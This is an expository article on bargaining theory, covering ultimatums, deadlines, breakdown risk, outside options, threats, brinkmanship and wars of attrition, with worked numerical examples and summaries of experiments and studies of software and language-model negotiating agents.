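# Bargaining when failure to agree ends the talks: ultimatums, deadlines, brinkmanship and commitment

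## How the threat of an end to talks sets the terms of a bargain

In bargaining, parties who could all gain from an agreement work out how to share the gain. A union and an employer bargain over wages, two governments over tariffs, and the two sides of a lawsuit over an out-of-court settlement. Such talks can often fail for good, as when the court gives its verdict or the seller signs with somebody else. Each side then has only what it can get without the deal. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, disagree about how this possibility affects the talks. It may bring agreement, since both sides lose if the talks fail, but it may also give each side a reason to wait in the hope that the other will give in to avoid failure.

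A party's *disagreement payoff* is what it receives if talks end without a deal. The *surplus* is the parties' combined gain from a deal compared with no deal. A *termination threat* is the prospect that failure to agree will end the talks for good. The rules or one of the parties may create this threat. Talks reach an *impasse* when they end without a deal even though one would have benefited every party.

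Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that these deals are contracts with binding terms.

### One hundred to divide

Suppose Ann and Ben have 100 to divide. If they fail, Ann has 20 from elsewhere and Ben has nothing, so the surplus is 80. Their talks could end in four ways:

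- **An ultimatum.** One of them makes a single offer, which the other can only accept or reject.
- **A fixed deadline.** They take turns making offers until a date that both know.
- **A random breakdown.** They may talk as long as they like, but after every refusal some outside event may stop them for good.
- **A walkout.** One of them leaves, at a moment of her or his own choosing, to take up something else.

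The 20 and the 0 stay the same throughout, and yet Ann's share can come out anywhere from 20 to 100.

The ultimatum is the easiest to solve, using backward induction, which means working out the last decision first and then the one before it. If Ben makes the offer, Ann can accept it or fall back on her 20, so she accepts anything above 20. Knowing this, Ben offers 20 or slightly more and keeps about 80. If Ann makes the offer, Ben has nothing to fall back on, so she keeps 100 or very nearly that. Whoever makes the offer takes the whole surplus. This result assumes that both care only about their own payoff, but people in experiments often reject offers this lopsided.

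Ann could try to improve her position by announcing that she will refuse anything under 60. If Ben believes her, he offers 60, and neither can then do better by changing only their own plan. Game theorists call such a pair of plans a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. But this equilibrium depends on a threat that Ann would not carry out. If Ben offered her 30, she would accept, because refusing would leave her with only 20.

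A threat is *credible* if the person making it would carry it out, either because it is in her interest or because she has bound herself to do so. The economist Reinhard Selten built this requirement into a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the players' plans must remain best replies from every point in the game onwards, including points that nobody expects to reach. In Ben's ultimatum, only the division of 80 to 20 meets this requirement. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), applies the same test to talks with many offers. They write that when a party calls its latest offer final, the other side can dismiss this as "mere bombast" unless the first party would gain by stopping there. The exception is a party that has bound itself beforehand, the central tactic in Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956).

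### More rounds before the deadline

Adding rounds before a fixed deadline can leave the terms the same as in a single ultimatum. If neither side loses anything by waiting and Ben makes the last offer, he can refuse everything until the end and then take his 80. Ann therefore can't get more than 20 by settling earlier.

Costs of delay weaken this effect. If both disagreement payoffs are zero and each round of delay takes a tenth off the value of any deal, the first proposer gets 100 when there is only one round. With two rounds, the other party makes the last offer and could take the whole sum a round later, which is worth 90 today, so the first proposer must offer 90 and keeps 10. The first proposer gets 91 with three rounds, 18 with four and 84 with five. The swings shrink slowly, and the first proposer still gets 46 with twenty rounds and 58 with twenty-one.

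The economist Ingolf Ståhl first studied games of alternating offers this way, working back from a known end. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein removed the end, leaving impatience as the only pressure to agree, and proved that the game has one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the first proposer makes an offer that the other accepts at once. In the example, the first proposer gets 52.6, the figure that the swings above converge towards. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears. Equally patient parties then split the 100 evenly, but if a deal loses value through delay twice as fast for Ben as for Ann, she gets two thirds.

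### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) left out the offers and counter-offers and asked what division two rational parties of equal skill should expect. He described each party's wants by a utility, a number that reflects how much the party values an outcome and how it ranks gambles between outcomes. He then assumed that no other available deal would be better for both parties, and that parties in symmetric positions get equal utility. He also assumed that if the parties would settle on a certain deal, they would still settle on it if some of the other deals were no longer available.

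Only one rule satisfies all of this. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the utilities from a deal, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ the utilities from having none, the parties choose the deal that makes the product

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)

as large as possible.

The proof starts by measuring each party's utility from its disagreement payoff and rescaling the two utilities, whose units are arbitrary, so that the deal with the largest product of utilities is the point (1, 1). No available deal can then have utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, some lottery between that deal and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, and such lotteries are also available deals. All the deals therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line where the utilities sum to 2. If every point in the square were available, the solution would be (1, 1) by symmetry and efficiency.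 Removing the deals that are not in fact available leaves (1, 1) available, so it is also the solution of the original problem.

When utility is simply money, each party gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the surplus. Ann gets 20 + 40 = 60, and Ben gets 40. The product of their gains, (60 − 20)(40 − 0) = 1,600, is larger than under any other division. A party that fears losing the deal gets a smaller share, and the effect can be large. Suppose both disagreement payoffs are zero and Ben dislikes gambles, so that his utility is the square root of his money. The product is then largest when Ann gets about 67 and Ben 33, instead of 50 each.

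Nash's assumptions do not mention any procedure, and one may fairly ask why people who haggle should end up where his product is largest.

### When each refusal may be the last

In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) kept Rubinstein's alternating offers but replaced impatience with a risk of breakdown. The parties do not mind waiting, but after each refusal there is a probability *p* that the talks end and each party receives its disagreement payoff.

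Take *p* as 10%, and let *x* be Ann's share when she proposes and *y* her share when Ben does. If she refuses Ben's offer, she has a 10% chance of ending with 20 and a 90% chance of making the next proposal, which gives her *x*. Ben offers just enough to match that:

*y* = 0.1 × 20 + 0.9*x*

When Ann proposes, Ben's refusal would bring him nothing with probability 10%, and otherwise the 100 − *y* that he gets as proposer. So she offers him

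100 − *x* = 0.9(100 − *y*)

The two equations give *x* = 62.1 and *y* = 57.9. The same steps work for any level of risk.

| Chance of breakdown after each refusal | Ann's share when she proposes | Ann's share when Ben proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 20 |
| 50% | 73.3 | 46.7 |
| 10% | 62.1 | 57.9 |
| 1% | 60.2 | 59.8 |

When the risk is 100%, the game is an ultimatum again, and the right to make the offer is worth the entire surplus. As the risk falls, that right loses its value and both columns approach 60, which is Nash's solution.

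Even a 1% risk of breakdown affects the terms and favours Ann, because the terms depend on how the two parties' potential losses compare. Near a division of 60 to 40, each would lose about 40 if the talks collapsed, so a small risk puts equal pressure on both. At 50 to 50, Ann would lose 30 and Ben 50, so Ben would be under more pressure to settle. In equilibrium, the parties agree on the first offer and the talks never break down, but the possibility of breakdown still determines the terms.

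### Why an outside option works differently

If the 20 is instead something Ann can leave the talks to take whenever she likes, such as a standing offer from another buyer, it is an *outside option*. When no outside event threatens the talks and only impatience pushes the two sides to agree, Ann gets about 50, rather than the 60 she got before.

If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by a tenth, Ann receives 52.6 when she proposes and 47.4 when Ben does. She would give up 47.4 for 20 by leaving, so her threat to leave is not credible and Ben can ignore it. Binmore and colleagues give the general principle in their survey: an outside option has no effect unless it is worth more than its owner would get by continuing to bargain. If Ann's option is worth 70, Ben has to match it, so she gets about 70 and he keeps about 30.

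The next table compares the two cases. Ben has nothing to fall back on, and the figures are the limits as the loss from a single refusal approaches zero.

| Ann's fallback | Her share if chance may end the talks | Her share if she must choose to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 |
| 70 | 85 | 70 |

A breakdown forces Ann to take the 20, and because it hurts her less than it hurts Ben, she can hold out a little longer. An outside option takes effect only if she chooses it, and she would not choose 20 over 47. In practice, the parties may face both impatience and the risk of breakdown. If the two weigh equally, Ann's figure in Nash's product is 10, halfway between 0 and 20, and she gets 55.

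Binmore and colleagues point out that economists' models of wage talks commonly use what each side could earn elsewhere as the disagreement payoff, without considering how the talks would actually end. On their analysis, a worker's other job offer should raise the wage only if it pays more than the worker would get from bargaining without it.

The result depends on details that look minor. In the version above, a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to keep it from leaving. The economist Avner Shaked studied a variant in which a party can leave right after the other side refuses its offer, as a dealer on the telephone might by hanging up. That party can then present an offer as final, and the game has several equilibria. The other side treats the threat as credible in only some of them. John Harsanyi and Selten, using a somewhat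 different model, reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options, which Binmore and colleagues call "worrying".

Immediate agreement also depends on the model's assumptions. If each round costs both parties the same fixed sum, rather than a percentage as in the example above, Rubinstein's game has many equilibria. In some of them, the parties reject offers and lose time even though each knows everything about the other. Shaked showed that when three parties must agree unanimously, any division can be an equilibrium unless the parties are very impatient. The figures of 60 and 50 apply to two parties with full information and a particular order of moves.

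### Threats that change the disagreement payoffs

So far the 20 and the 0 have been treated as given. Nash's first paper covered only cases where neither party can affect the other's welfare without consent, which excludes much real bargaining. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations involving threats. Each party first commits to an action it will take if the talks fail. The two threats determine the disagreement payoffs, and the parties then bargain from those payoffs.

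When the parties divide 100 in money, Nash's solution gives Ann

(100 + *d*₁ − *d*₂) / 2

where *d*₁ is her disagreement payoff and *d*₂ is Ben's. Only the difference between the two matters. Suppose Ann can threaten a lawsuit that would cost her 10 and Ben 20 if they fail to agree. The disagreement payoffs become 10 and −20, and her share rises from 60 to 65. A lawsuit that cost her 20 and Ben 10 would lower it to 55.

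Harsanyi stated the rule generally: a threat helps its maker only if carrying it out would raise the opponent's cost of conflict by a larger proportion than the maker's own. At the original 60 to 40 split, failure costs Ann and Ben 40 each. The first lawsuit would raise Ann's cost by a quarter and Ben's by a half, so it meets this condition.

Ann's threat to sue works only if it binds her. Once the talks have failed, suing would cost her 10 and bring her nothing, so without a binding commitment she would not sue and Ben would not need to pay her to refrain. Binmore and colleagues likewise caution that the conclusions of Nash's theory as a whole are meaningful only if bargainers cannot revise the threats they have committed to.

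### The game of chicken

Nash also considered what happens when both parties bind themselves to a demand at the same time. Each gets what it demanded if the demands total no more than 100, and its disagreement payoff otherwise. Backward induction cannot predict the outcome, because neither party moves last. Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 and gives Ann at least 20 is an equilibrium. For example, if Ann demands 75, Ben can do no better than demand 25, and if he demands 25, she can do no better than demand 75. Nash narrowed down these equilibria by supposing that the parties are slightly unsure how much there is to divide, so that demanding a little more always adds a small risk of disagreement. As the uncertainty shrinks, the equilibria that lead to agreement converge on 60 for Ann and 40 for Ben.

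Without such a device, the problem is a version of *chicken*, a game named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In this example, failure now leaves both parties with nothing, and each can either hold out for 70 or settle. Each cell lists Ann's payoff first.

| | Ben holds out | Ben settles |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann holds out** | 0, 0 | 70, 30 |
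| **Ann settles** | 30, 70 | 50, 50 |

Ann should settle if she expects Ben to hold out, since 30 is better than nothing, and hold out if she expects him to settle. There are two equilibria in which one party holds out and the other settles, and each party prefers the one in which it holds out. In a third equilibrium, each party chooses at random, holding out with a probability of 40%, which makes the other indifferent between holding out and settling. The talks then fail 16% of the time, and each party's expected payoff is 42, less than the 50 each would get if both settled.

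The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) applies the same game to two countries that dispute a territory and must decide whether to mobilise their armies. In its view, one side will give way if something, such as a small difference in what the two stand to gain, marks it out as the one expected to. Otherwise, it considers the random equilibrium more plausible, and with it a real chance of war. That equilibrium is a rather delicate basis for a forecast because, as Harsanyi noted at the Nobel Prize seminar on Nash's work, each player has endless other strategies that would do just as well, which makes it potentially unstable. He addressed this by showing that nearly every equilibrium of this kind can represent a game in which the players' payoffs fluctuate slightly and each player has a definite best choice at any moment.

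If one accepts the random equilibrium, the payoffs determine how often the talks fail. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences recommends limiting the winner's gain and increasing the loser's payoff. With payoffs of 60 and 40 instead of 70 and 30, each party holds out only 20% of the time, and failures drop from 16% to 4%. Making failure less painful makes it more frequent. If both parties receive 20 when the talks collapse, each holds out two thirds of the time and the talks fail in 44% of cases. The parties then waste about 27 of the 100 on average, compared with 16 when failure left them with nothing.

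## The view that a final end produces agreement

Making failure worse for both parties made it rarer in the game of chicken, and the case for a final end to talks starts from the same idea. If both parties know that the talks will stop for good after a certain offer, and what each would then lose, they can work out how the last exchange would go and settle on those terms at once. Holding out gains them nothing, because it can't change how the talks would end.

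### Three rounds and a last offer

In the three-round version of Ann and Ben's bargaining, Ann makes the first and third offers and Ben makes the second. The sum they are dividing is 100 in the first round, 90 in the second and 81 in the third. If they never agree, both get nothing.

In the third round, Ben can only accept Ann's offer or get nothing, so Ann keeps all 81. In the second round, Ben therefore has to offer her 81 of the 90 and keeps 9. In the first round, Ann needs to offer him only 9, and she keeps 91. Ben accepts, so the later rounds never take place.

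If the offers could alternate for ever, Ann would get only the 52.6 of Rubinstein's game. That figure follows because whoever proposes always faces the same situation on a smaller scale. If *x* is what a proposer gets out of every 100, Ann must offer Ben as much as he would get by refusing and proposing next, which is nine tenths of *x*:

100 − *x* = 0.9*x*

The calculation assumes that a proposer always gets the same share. The hard part of Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) was proving that no other equilibrium exists. Shaked and the economist John Sutton later found a short argument. Let *M* be the most and *m* the least that a proposer gets in any equilibrium. The other party always accepts more than 0.9*M*, so *m* is at least 100 − 0.9*M*. It never accepts less than 0.9*m*, so *M* is at most 100 − 0.9*m*. The gap between *M* and *m* is therefore at most nine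 tenths of itself, so it must be zero.

The right to make a last offer in the third round is thus worth about 38 to Ann. More generally, if a fraction *δ* of the value survives each round of delay and there are *n* rounds, the first proposer gets

100 (1 + *δ*ⁿ) / (1 + *δ*)

when she also makes the last offer, and the same expression with a minus sign before *δ*ⁿ when the other party makes it. The term *δ*ⁿ is the fraction of the value that would still be there in one more round. It is 0.73 with three rounds and 0.12 with twenty, so a deadline that is distant, compared with the cost of waiting, gives little power to anyone.

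Ann and Ben's impatience is enough to make them agree at once, with or without a final round. A final round matters more where impatience leaves many equilibria, as it does when each round costs both parties the same fixed sum. If that sum is 1 and Ann again makes the third and last offer, she would take 100 in that round, so Ben has to offer her 99 in the second and keeps 1. Waiting for that 1 would cost him 1, so Ann can keep the whole 100 in the first round. The final round therefore reduces many possible outcomes to one very unequal outcome.

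### How much the last offer is worth in practice

Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, designed a game in which a deadline should move almost everything from one player to the other. A proposer offers a responder some of 25 tokens, and every offer must leave each player at least one. If the responder refuses, the proposer must either raise the offer by at least one token or stop, which leaves both with nothing.

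Without a deadline, the responder should do extremely well. A proposer who cares only about money would always rather raise the offer than stop, so the responder can keep refusing until the offer reaches 24 tokens. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second, when no time remains for a better offer, and offer a single token. In the experiment, 96 people, mostly students in Boston, played 25 games each for five cents a token. The failure rates below are calculated from the number of agreements that Gneezy and colleagues report.

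| | No deadline | Three minutes | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted tokens for the responder | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Average accepted offer | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Games without a deal | 13% | 20% | 22% |
| Games without a deal, last five games only | 2% | 12% | 22% |

The deadline helped the proposer, as the theory predicts, but by two or three tokens instead of the predicted 23. Talks with a deadline also failed more often, and this difference grew as the players gained experience. This is some evidence against the view that a final end produces agreement.

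The results without a deadline show why the predicted shares are so far off. Proposers refused to continue in 38 of 300 games, and 25 of those refusals came after the responder had turned down 13 tokens. Most of these proposers could have had a deal worth 11 tokens to them by offering one more, but they chose to get nothing. A threat to end the talks is not credible from someone who wants only money, but proposers carried it out often enough that responders did better, on average, by accepting 13 tokens than by refusing them in the hope of 14.

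A wider set of experiments gives the view more support. Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998), in *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation*, pooled earlier results and found that high time pressure brought more concessions and made agreement more likely. Time pressure affected negotiators' behaviour more when the deadline was near or the negotiation was simple, and less when the opponent was inflexible and bargained hard, which is when a negotiator would most want a deadline to work.

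### Software agents that settle without delay

Software agents can be built without the pride and sense of fairness that people bring to bargaining. *Multiagent negotiation under time constraints* (Kraus, Wilkenfeld and Zlotkin, 1995) adapts Rubinstein's model to software agents that have to share a resource or divide up tasks. Some agents lose as the talks go on and others gain, as an agent might if it can use the resource in the meantime. With the right strategies, the agents reach efficient agreements without delay, even when conditions change during the talks. These strategies are simple enough to program, and they are stable, meaning that nobody could profit by building an agent that bargained differently while the others kept to theirs.

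*Automated Negotiation and Decision Making in Multiagent Environments* (Kraus, 2001) describes talks with no limit on the number of periods. In each period one agent makes an offer, and every other agent accepts, refuses or opts out without knowing the others' answers. If all accept, the offer takes effect. If any agent opts out, the talks end for everyone. Otherwise, another agent makes an offer in the next period. The threat of termination therefore comes from the agents themselves, and it rules out any agreement that one of them likes less than opting out.

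Kraus's main example is a group of data centres that must decide where to store new material, modelled on those that held NASA's earth-observation data. If one of them opts out, a fixed allocation applies. Kraus reports that negotiation gave better results than NASA's policy of assigning topics to centres in advance. But the threat to opt out does not by itself determine the allocation. Any allocation that every centre likes at least as much as opting out can be an equilibrium, reached in the first period, and there are usually several. To choose among them, each centre proposes an allocation and they adopt, for instance, the one with the highest total utility.

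When centres have private information, each must announce what it alone knows before the talks, and the group punishes any centre that it catches lying. This makes honest reporting in each centre's interest, and the talks then go ahead as if everyone had been fully informed from the start. Prompt agreement in these cases therefore depends on prior disclosure. For larger groups, Kraus and Wilkenfeld (1991), in *Negotiations over Time in a Multi-Agent Environment*, claimed only that delay could be shortened, and in some cases avoided.

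Language-model agents have no such proven strategies, although they seem to reach agreement easily enough in simple cases. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had two models negotiate either in free conversation or under alternating-offers rules, 30 times in each condition. Every negotiation under the rules ended in a deal, compared with about 97% and 93% in free conversation, a difference of one or two negotiations. They counted a negotiation as successful if it reached agreement before a limit on turns or time, so the comparison concerns the format of the offers and cannot show what a final end contributes.

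### Negotiators who expect a deadline to hurt them

The psychologist Don Moore found that negotiators were not glad of a shared end, although the theory implies that one is useful. *Bounded Awareness* (Bazerman and Chugh, 2005) describes his experiment, in which a buyer and a seller would both get nothing if they failed to agree. Moore gave one of them a deadline that both knew about. The deadline put the same pressure on both, because when time runs out for one party it runs out for the other too, but the negotiators believed that it weakened the party that had it.

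In another experiment, Moore made delay costly for one party only, and let that party set a firm deadline that would end its disadvantage. Most declined. Rubinstein's model suggests how much they could lose by declining. If each round costs Ann 2 and Ben nothing, and the talks can go on for ever, Ann gets nothing, because Ben can wait as long as he likes. With a deadline one or two rounds away and an even chance of making the last offer, she could expect about half. Moore's negotiators did not have to take turns, so these figures do not apply to his experiment, but a deadline would still help the party for whom delay is costly. Bazerman and Chugh's explanation is that people concentrate on their own position and overlook how the rules affect the other side.

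Moore (2004), in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, applied the point to secret deadlines. Suppose Ann has to stop at noon and Ben thinks they have all day. Ann hurries and makes concessions while Ben takes his time, and they may run out of time before he concedes anything. If she tells him about her deadline, he has to hurry too. Gino and Moore (2008), in *Why Negotiators Should Reveal Their Deadlines*, also advised disclosure, but Moore has since stated that Francesca Gino ran that study and collected and analysed its data. A Harvard investigation found Gino responsible for misconduct in other papers, which she disputes. The 2008 study deserves little weight until someone repeats it.

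The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Famous Negotiations Cases* offers an example from basketball. In the summer of 1998, National Basketball Association team owners locked out their players in a dispute over a new labour contract, and six months of talks produced no agreement. The owners then announced that they would cancel the rest of the season unless the two sides agreed by January 7, 1999. The date meant little in itself, but the owners had publicly committed themselves to it. The parties settled in the early hours of January 6, on terms that strongly favoured the owners. The outcome fits the view, since the side that set the deadline got the better deal. The timing fits less well, because parties who foresaw how the talks would end should have settled when the owners announced the deadline and avoided the last weeks of losses.

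### When only the buyer knows what the deal is worth

Everything so far assumes that each party knows what the other would gain from a deal. Suppose instead that a seller has an item worth nothing to her and between 0 and 100 to a buyer. All values in that range are equally likely, and only the buyer knows the true one. Some price would almost always suit both of them.

The seller names one price under a *no-retry rule*, which means that the parties cannot reopen the talks after a refusal. At a price of *p*, the buyer accepts with probability (100 − *p*)/100, so the seller earns on average

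*p*(100 − *p*) / 100

The seller's expected profit is largest at a price of 50, where it is 25. Half of the possible deals fail at that price. These are the less valuable half, worth 25 each on average, so the expected loss is 12.5 out of a possible surplus of 50, or a quarter. Both parties behave rationally and know that the talks are final. The seller accepts a high risk of impasse because a lower price would lose her more on sales she would have made at 50 than it would gain her from extra sales.

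Once the buyer has refused, the seller knows that the item is worth less than 50 to him and would like to come back with an offer of 25. Suppose the rules allow her one such return, and the delay takes a tenth off the value of a deal. Her best second price is half of the highest value that the buyer might still have. A buyer who expects that discount is choosier about the first price. If the item is worth *c* to him, he is indifferent between buying now and waiting when

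*c* − *p* = 0.9(*c* − *c*/2)

so the first price can be only 0.55*c*. The seller does best by asking 46.5 and then 42.3. Buyers with values from 50 to about 84, who would have paid 50 under the no-retry rule, now wait for the lower price. The seller's average revenue falls to 23.3. Being able to try again has made her worse off.

With unlimited returns, the effect becomes much stronger. If each round of delay takes a fraction *d* off the value, then in the simplest equilibrium the seller opens at

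100√*d* / (1 + √*d*)

and divides the price by 1 + √*d* after each refusal. The next table gives average results, and the last three columns add up to the 50 that the parties could share.

| Returns after a refusal | Value lost per round of delay | Opening price | Seller's revenue | Buyer's gain | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| One | 10% | 46.5 | 23.3 | 15.1 | 11.6 |
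| Unlimited | 10% | 24.0 | 12.0 | 32.0 | 6.0 |
| Unlimited | 1% | 9.1 | 4.5 | 43.2 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | 0.1% | 3.1 | 1.5 | 47.7 | 0.8 |

As the parties become more patient, or the rounds shorter, the price falls towards the seller's cost of zero and trade becomes nearly certain. The economist Ronald Coase conjectured this in 1972 about a monopolist who sells something durable, such as land, to customers who can wait for the next price cut. Theorists have since proved the *Coase conjecture* for equilibria like the one in the table, in which the buyer looks only at the current price. This example also has equilibria in which the seller keeps her price high for a long time, because a single cut would lead the buyer to expect many more.

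Here a final end reduces agreement, contrary to its supporters' hopes. Compared with unlimited returns at a 10% cost of delay, it doubles both the seller's revenue and the loss. Only the seller wants this rule. Other rules for ending talks can recover some of the lost deals.

Private information can also prevent a deal. Bazerman and Chugh discuss a standard exercise in which one company may make a single offer for another. The target is worth between 0 and 100 to its owners, who know the figure, and 50% more to the buyer, who does not know it. Every sale would create value. But if the buyer offers 60, the owners accept only when the firm is worth less than 60 to them, or 30 on average. The firm is then worth an average of 45 to the buyer, who loses 15. Any other offer loses a quarter of its price in the same way, so the best offer is nothing. Most people who try the exercise offer between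 50 and 75.

The impasse arises because the buyer does not know what the firm is worth, so more rounds of bargaining would not end it. Under any procedure, the owners of a poor firm can bargain as if they owned a better one. To keep them from gaining by this, the buyer would have to leave all owners, taken together, with gains of twice the surplus that their sales create.

### What the view takes for granted

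The argument that a final end produces agreement therefore holds best when the parties know each other's payoffs, or can first reveal them honestly, as Kraus's data centres do. The end must also be binding, because a buyer who expects the seller to come back will wait for a lower price. And the parties must care mostly about their own payoffs, unlike the proposers in Gneezy and colleagues' study.

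For a final end to produce agreement, both sides must also know how close it is. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) models bargaining in which the responding party may not know whether the current period is the last. When memory is perfect, the proposer gets its preferred terms at once. When it is imperfect, there is also an equilibrium in which the responding party gets the better terms, because it would refuse anything less in the belief that time remains. In another equilibrium, both sides randomise, and agreement can come late or not at all. If each side instead has its own deadline and hides it from the other, some theorists predict that both will wait.

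## The view that a final end produces waiting

When each side hides its deadline, neither can tell which of the other's offers is the last. Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, analysed two software agents that divide a fixed sum, each with a firm deadline that only it knows. Either agent may make or accept an offer at any moment. Sandholm and Vulkan proved that in the only equilibrium outcome, both agents wait until the earlier deadline, when the agent that faces it gives the other the whole sum.

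### Why an early offer reveals weakness

Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100, have nothing to fall back on and lose nothing by waiting. Each has a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten hours. If both wait, the one with the later deadline gets the whole 100. Ann's deadline is four hours away, so she has a 40% chance of outlasting Ben, and an even split looks attractive to her. It would look attractive only to someone with less than five hours left.

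So if Ann offers 50, Ben learns that she has less than five hours. If he has three hours himself, he has a 60% chance of outlasting her, so he refuses. He would accept only with less than two and a half hours left. But Ann has four hours, so she would outlast any Ben who would accept, and could take everything by waiting. She therefore loses if her offer is accepted. She gains from making the offer only if she has less than an hour and a quarter. Ben can work that out too, and each further step of this reasoning halves the figure until nobody would make the offer or accept it.

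Sandholm and Vulkan conclude that rational agents never agree to a division that gives both of them something. In most cases an agent's payoff does not depend on its impatience or its dislike of risk, whereas in Rubinstein's game impatience determines the shares. To improve such an agent's payoff, its designer would have to give it a later deadline.

When Ann's deadline arrives, she would like to present her last offer as an ultimatum, since Ben also gets nothing once she leaves. But Ben cannot tell that her time is up, and if he gave in to people who said theirs was, everyone would immediately say so. If Ann could prove it, she would be in the same position as anyone making a final offer. This fits Moore's advice to reveal deadlines, provided that the other side has some reason to believe they are real.

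The theory predicts late deals rather than failed ones. In the example, the first deadline falls after three hours and twenty minutes on average, and the parties waste none of the 100 if their time is worth nothing. But the theory requires one party to give up everything at the last moment, and people often refuse such terms even when refusing leaves them with nothing.

Sandholm and Vulkan also describe a protocol that leads to the same outcome and gives each agent a best strategy whatever the other does. For example, a neutral program could ask both agents for their deadlines and, when the earlier deadline arrives, award everything to the agent with the later one. Any extra wins an agent gained by overstating its deadline would come too late for it to use. The agents would not have to guess about each other, but they would still have to wait until the earlier deadline.

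### The war of attrition

A party may also hide whether it is willing to compromise. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) studied talks with no deadline in which each party may be an *obstinate type*, which always demands the same share and never accepts less. All other parties are flexible and want only a large payoff soon. A flexible party can imitate an obstinate one, and the other side cannot tell which it is facing.

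Suppose Ann and Ben each demand 60 of the 100, and each has a 5% chance of being obstinate. A deal loses value continuously at a rate of 10% per period. Whoever gives in gets the remaining 40. This is a *war of attrition*, a contest in which each side waits for the other to concede, though both lose by waiting.

Consider Ann's choice between conceding now and holding out for another hundredth of a period. The delay takes 0.1% off the 40 she could have now, which is 0.04. If Ben concedes in that time, she gets 60 and is 20 better off. Waiting is therefore worth exactly what it costs if Ben concedes with a probability of 0.04/20, or 0.2%, in each hundredth of a period. That is a rate of 0.2 per period. In general, if both parties demand a share *a* and delay costs a fraction *r* per period, the concession rate is

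*r*(1 − *a*) / (2*a* − 1)

In equilibrium, each party must concede at a random moment, at exactly this rate. If Ben conceded faster, Ann would hold out for certain, and he would do better to give in at once. If he conceded more slowly, she would give in at once, and he would do better to wait.

Only flexible parties concede, so the longer Ben holds out, the more likely he is to be obstinate. The probability that he is still holding out after *t* periods is *e*^(−0.2*t*). Once this falls to 5%, a flexible Ben would already have conceded, so he must be obstinate. This takes −ln(0.05)/0.2 periods, or about 15.

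| Periods since the start | Chance that a party still holding out is obstinate | Talks still open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% |
| 2 | 7% | 45% |
| 5 | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 37% | 2% |
| 15 | 100% | 0.25% |

A flexible Ann is willing to concede at the start, which would give her 40, so her expected payoff from the whole contest is also 40. The same is true of Ben, so about 20 of the 100 is lost, nearly all of it to delay. The talks last about two and a half periods on average and end in permanent disagreement only if both parties are obstinate, which happens once in 400 cases.

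### Why nobody proposes a compromise

Both parties would gain by splitting the 100 evenly at the start. But an obstinate type would never propose an even split, so a party that proposes one reveals that it is flexible. Levin (2006) writes in *Bargaining and Reputation*, lecture notes on the model, that revealing this "basically means admitting defeat".

The economist Roger Myerson had shown why. Suppose Ann has proposed 50, and Ben, who may be obstinate, keeps demanding 60. She will keep refusing only if she thinks he is likely to give up soon. Each time he doesn't, she becomes surer that he never will, so she will give in by some latest date. Just before that date, Ben has no reason to give up, because he need only wait a little longer. Ann therefore gains nothing by holding out so long, and she gives in earlier. The same reasoning applies to the earlier date, and if the parties can make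 offers often enough, she gives in almost immediately. The argument resembles the one behind the Coase conjecture, with the obstinate party taking the place of the buyer who values the item least.

Abreu and Gul used this step to prove that the order and timing of offers do not affect the outcome, so long as both sides can make offers frequently. Their theory avoids a weakness of models with full information, in which the order of moves can change each side's share.

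It also gives the parties a reason to be moderate. Suppose Ben raises his demand to 70 and Ann keeps hers at 60. Under the formulas for unequal demands, Ann concedes at a rate of 0.133 and Ben at 0.1, so she would take about 22 periods to convince him that she is obstinate, and he would take 30 to convince her. But both must be convinced at the same time, because a flexible party gives in as soon as it is sure that the other never will. To make up the difference, Ben has to give in immediately with a probability of 53%. Ann's expected payoff rises to about 46, while his stays at 40.

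The effect grows as obstinate types become rarer. If only one person in a million is obstinate, Ben gives in at once 97% of the time and hardly anything is lost through delay. Abreu and Gul showed that when the parties can choose from a wide range of demands, they pick demands that are almost compatible and end up with the shares that Rubinstein's game would give them. In the even contest of 60 against 60, the loss of 20 remains however rare obstinacy is, but only because the two sides match exactly. So the war of attrition can explain long delays only if obstinate people are fairly common or something else keeps the parties apart.

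Hidden production costs can delay agreement. In *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023), a seller has either high or low production costs, and the buyer does not know which. The buyer may offer a price between the two. A high-cost seller would lose money at that price, so its refusal is credible, and it can demand the entire surplus. A low-cost seller would like to imitate it, and only a long wait after the high demand makes that unprofitable. If the two costs are far enough apart and the low one is likely enough, the delay remains even when there are almost no obstinate types.

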